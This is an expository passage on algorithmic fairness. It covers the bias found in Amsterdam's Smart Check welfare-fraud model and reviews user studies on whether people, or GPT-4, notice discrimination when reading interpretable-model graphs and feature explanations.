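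Finally, chance could explain some of the difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and 15% of the men received wrongful flags, a 22% higher rate for women would mean a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. If the rate for men was 30%, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be unlikely to explain it.

### The features behind the gap

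Lighthouse Reports compared errors between groups of applicants before and after reweighting, dividing the applicants in eight ways, such as by sex, citizenship and age. Neither this analysis nor the city's register entry traces the gaps between groups to particular features. The journalists used the model files to see how Smart Check would score a hypothetical applicant, which shows how features affect one person's score but does not explain a difference between groups.

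The city could have shown how much each feature contributed to the gap in average scores between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by publishing 30 averages, one per group for each of the 15 features (plus two for each pair term, if the model had any). Restricting the averages to applicants whom reviewers had cleared would have brought the result closer to a breakdown of the gap in wrongful flags. The averages would not have divided the gap in flags exactly, because flags depended on a cutoff, but they could have shown whether housing, assets or earlier benefits contributed most, and whether the same features were responsible before and after the reversal.

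European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or fabricated numbers, though it saw no sign of this. A bigger worry was that the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets. The city's results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. These problems make small differences after reweighting less certain, but they are unlikely to account for the near doubling of wrongful flags for people with a non-Western nationality.

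### The dispute over stopping

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Groot Wassink thought it would have been very hard for him to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

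Some critics would have objected even if the results had been better. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, asked the city in March 2022 to end the experiment. It said that the algorithm affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its objections persuaded the developers to use fewer features and to drop age. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, credits the council with "valuable input" on a page that does not mention that the council wanted the project stopped. De Zwart questioned whether a government may ever use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

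Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. That is a good question, since nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. But even under an equal standard, the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model, which led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved them. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

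## Whether people reading the graphs notice bias

Anyone with Smart Check's files could look up every score in the model, but Amsterdam's analysts found its bias by counting wrongful flags in each group. The usual argument for additive models instead depends on a person looking at a graph and realizing that something is wrong. Researchers have tested how often people do this, but their results come from particular participants using the software of the time, and better displays or training could lead to different results.

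### Data scientists and planted errors

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of additive models. The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model of incomes in the Adult census data. Six used an additive model in the InterpretML software, and the other five used SHAP, which divides each prediction of a more complicated model among its features. Three of the researchers had also written the paper that introduced InterpretML, so they were partly testing their own tool.

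The researchers had damaged the data beforehand. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predictions spiked at exactly 38. Participants had to find four such flaws with the help of the graphs:

| Planted flaw | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
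| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

Together, the participants noticed a flaw 11 times out of a possible 44. The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted and the researchers asked about each affected feature by name. Participants still rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One user of the additive model saw the spike at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". The sample of 11 people is so small that the share of all data scientists who would notice the spike could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%.

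None of these flaws was discrimination. But uneven policing can leave the shape of a curve unchanged, as in the invented city, so people would probably notice it even less often than the spike at 38.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features seemed to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model. Users of the additive model were more sceptical of the rearranged version than SHAP users were, and they also read the graphs more accurately and with less effort.

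Few participants mentioned suspicion, and about two thirds leaned towards deploying the model. Across both tools, only 1.9% accurately explained what the score axis of a feature's graph measured, and another 7.5% were partly right. Someone who doesn't know that the score axis in an additive model shows a contribution to the log-odds can see that the graph is higher for one racial group than for another, but can't judge whether the difference is large.

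Some of the answers concerned discrimination. One SHAP user looked at the most important features and concluded that race and sex bias hardly affected the model. Another asked whether a lender should approve married people and turn down single ones. The second response was more useful because marital status is associated with sex in these data.

A ranking of features by importance can also hide a large difference that affects few people, because importance is usually the average absolute size of a feature's contributions. If a model's scores for two groups differ by 0.6, that average is 0.3 when the groups are equally large but only about 0.11 when one group makes up a tenth of the data.

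People with more machine learning experience read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Training may therefore help, although the survey can't separate its effect from that of other differences between experienced and inexperienced people.

### Explanations that show gender or a women's college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues studied discrimination in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They took records of about 14,000 small loans and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that women were late with repayments more often. They trained logistic regression models on this data. Some models used gender, while others used the borrower's college, a proxy for gender because some of the colleges admitted only women.

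The 350 participants, recruited online, each judged two sets of ten applicants while seeing a model's predictions. Some also saw a bar for each feature showing how far it moved the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. The bars show each feature's contribution for one applicant in an additive model, so the experiment tested explanations of individual cases, not whole feature graphs.

After the first ten applicants, everyone learned that the model had accepted women much less often than men. Some of those who saw colleges also got a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with gender. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies. The table shows changes in participants' five-point ratings of the model's fairness and in the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's. This ratio was about 0.67 for the models' own decisions. "n.s." marks changes that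 were not statistically significant.

| What changed | Perceived fairness | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bars added, gender shown | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| Bars added, college shown | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed to people with bars, gender shown | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| Bias disclosed to people with bars, college shown | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias and college associations disclosed to people with bars | −0.66 | +0.16 |

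People recognized that the model was unfair if they saw a bar for gender, but not if they saw a bar for college. A shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference, because the margin of error for the college result is about 0.17 points, which makes a fall anywhere near 0.89 very unlikely.

Yet the bars made decisions less equal in both cases, even when people recognized the unfairness. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalize the predictions. Before the disclosure, one participant who saw the bars wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, and the bar was negative only because of the invented link between gender and repayment. A reader could just as easily find an innocent reason for the step on the invented city's neighbourhood graph.

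The bars also raised participants' measured accuracy by two to four percentage points. But the researchers measured accuracy against loan outcomes they had deliberately skewed against women, so rejecting more women could count as an improvement. An organization that tested its staff against biased records would have the same problem.

Participants with bars became more critical of the model and more even in their decisions after learning about the bias and the colleges' associations with gender, though one participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Practice or the survey's questions about fairness may have caused some of the change, because everyone learned about the bias after judging the first set of applicants and before judging the second. People who had both the bars and the full disclosure treated women and men no more equally than people who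 had neither, so the disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm the bars did to decisions.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

Showing people how a model works can also distract them from the case they are judging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the model's coefficients.

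The important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom whatever the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The reported test statistics imply modest differences of about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

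The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning about the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with information. Welfare caseworkers or judges might similarly benefit from assessing a case before they see a score, although none of the experiments tested this.

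Clear models may still be useful to auditors despite these results. The researchers used the visible coefficient for bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would misprice. They had time to study the whole model and were looking for a weakness, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment after another. An expert who examines a model's graph for race before deployment is in a much better position to notice bias than an official who sees a list of contributions beside each application.

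### The fairness benefits claimed for explanations

Claims about explanations often go well beyond such evidence. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types. They define explainable AI broadly enough to include both models that are readable by design and explanations added to other models afterwards:

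| Claimed benefit | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|
| Achieving fairness in general | Both, usually without saying how |
| Reporting whether a model is fair | Both: readable models, and tools such as LIME and SHAP |
| Finding the sources of unfairness | Mostly added explanations, such as importance scores |
| Reducing unfairness | Both: rule lists trained under fairness constraints, and training penalties based on SHAP |
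| Informing people's judgments of fairness | Both |
| Improving people's perceptions of fairness | Both |
| Letting people apply their own idea of fairness | Both |

Improving how people see a model is a doubtful goal when the model is unfair. In the loan experiment, the bars for gender were informative because they lowered people's opinion of the model.

Some of the survey's objections apply to explanations from separate methods such as LIME and SHAP, but not to an additive model's own graphs. These methods can misrepresent the model they explain, and a dishonest developer can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look innocent.

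Other objections also apply to additive models. Deck and colleagues point out that a model can give race little importance and still produce unequal outcomes, because other features may carry the same information or the recorded outcome may differ between racial groups. A developer who can choose among equally accurate models can also choose the one whose graphs look least troubling.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran a large test of added explanations on language models that detect hate speech, with mixed results. They replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the prediction changed. They then checked whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave these words more weight when the change was larger. The best variants did, and they also identified bias better than language models'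 own judgments. But the explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The comparison was automatic, so it measured how much information the explanations contained but didn't test whether a person would have noticed it.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that explanations added afterwards can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Their standard requires explanations to follow the same distribution in every group for people with the same relevant features. Whether the city's model without the group term passes depends on which features count as relevant. It passes if both arrests and neighbourhood count, because everyone with the same values gets the same explanation. It fails if only arrests count, because members of group 1 more often get the extra half point for neighbourhood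 1. A formal test therefore can't replace the judgment about whether neighbourhood is a legitimate feature.

### Language models as readers

Software could read more graphs than a person would. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 on the graphs of additive models. GPT-4 performed well on simple tasks with individual graphs, and the researchers then used its descriptions of single graphs to summarize whole models. When they asked it to criticize a model of pneumonia deaths and look for surprising patterns, GPT-4 suggested that the model might have learned an inaccurate pattern for creatinine because few patients had very high levels.

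This is a sensible hypothesis, but a graph can look odd for other reasons. The asthma effect, for example, came from intensive care, not from a shortage of cases. A language model with medical knowledge could suggest both explanations, but someone would have to check the number of patients and their treatment. The creatinine example also doesn't test whether GPT-4 would recognize racial or sexual discrimination. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so its mistakes don't reliably predict what current models would miss.

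Language models may have an advantage in spotting proxies because they have been trained on many facts about the world. One participant in the loan experiment hesitated over an applicant because they *thought* Bryn Mawr was a women's college. A language model could probably identify it as one without a chart, and could flag the features in a list that might reveal sex or race.

Neither a person nor a language model can tell from the neighbourhood graph alone whether neighbourhood affects the outcome or only stands in for group. A good test would therefore include harmless features as well as proxies and count false alarms. For example, if two of a model's 15 graphs contain a proxy effect and a reader flags 12 graphs, including those two, the reader has found every proxy, but ten of the 12 warnings are wrong.

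### From a race graph to a neighbourhood graph

A reader can spot direct dependence on race just by finding the graph labelled "race" and comparing its heights. But the graph for a proxy, such as neighbourhood, isn't labelled as one, so the reader has to suspect it before they have any reason to get data on group membership and refit the model with the group included.

A developer could do this work in advance and print two numbers beside the neighbourhood graph: how much neighbourhood adds to the group gap, and how large its step is once the model includes the group. Readers then wouldn't have to suspect bias on their own. The loan experiment gives a reason to keep these numbers with the graph, because some participants who had seen the chart of colleges later struggled to remember which ones admitted men.
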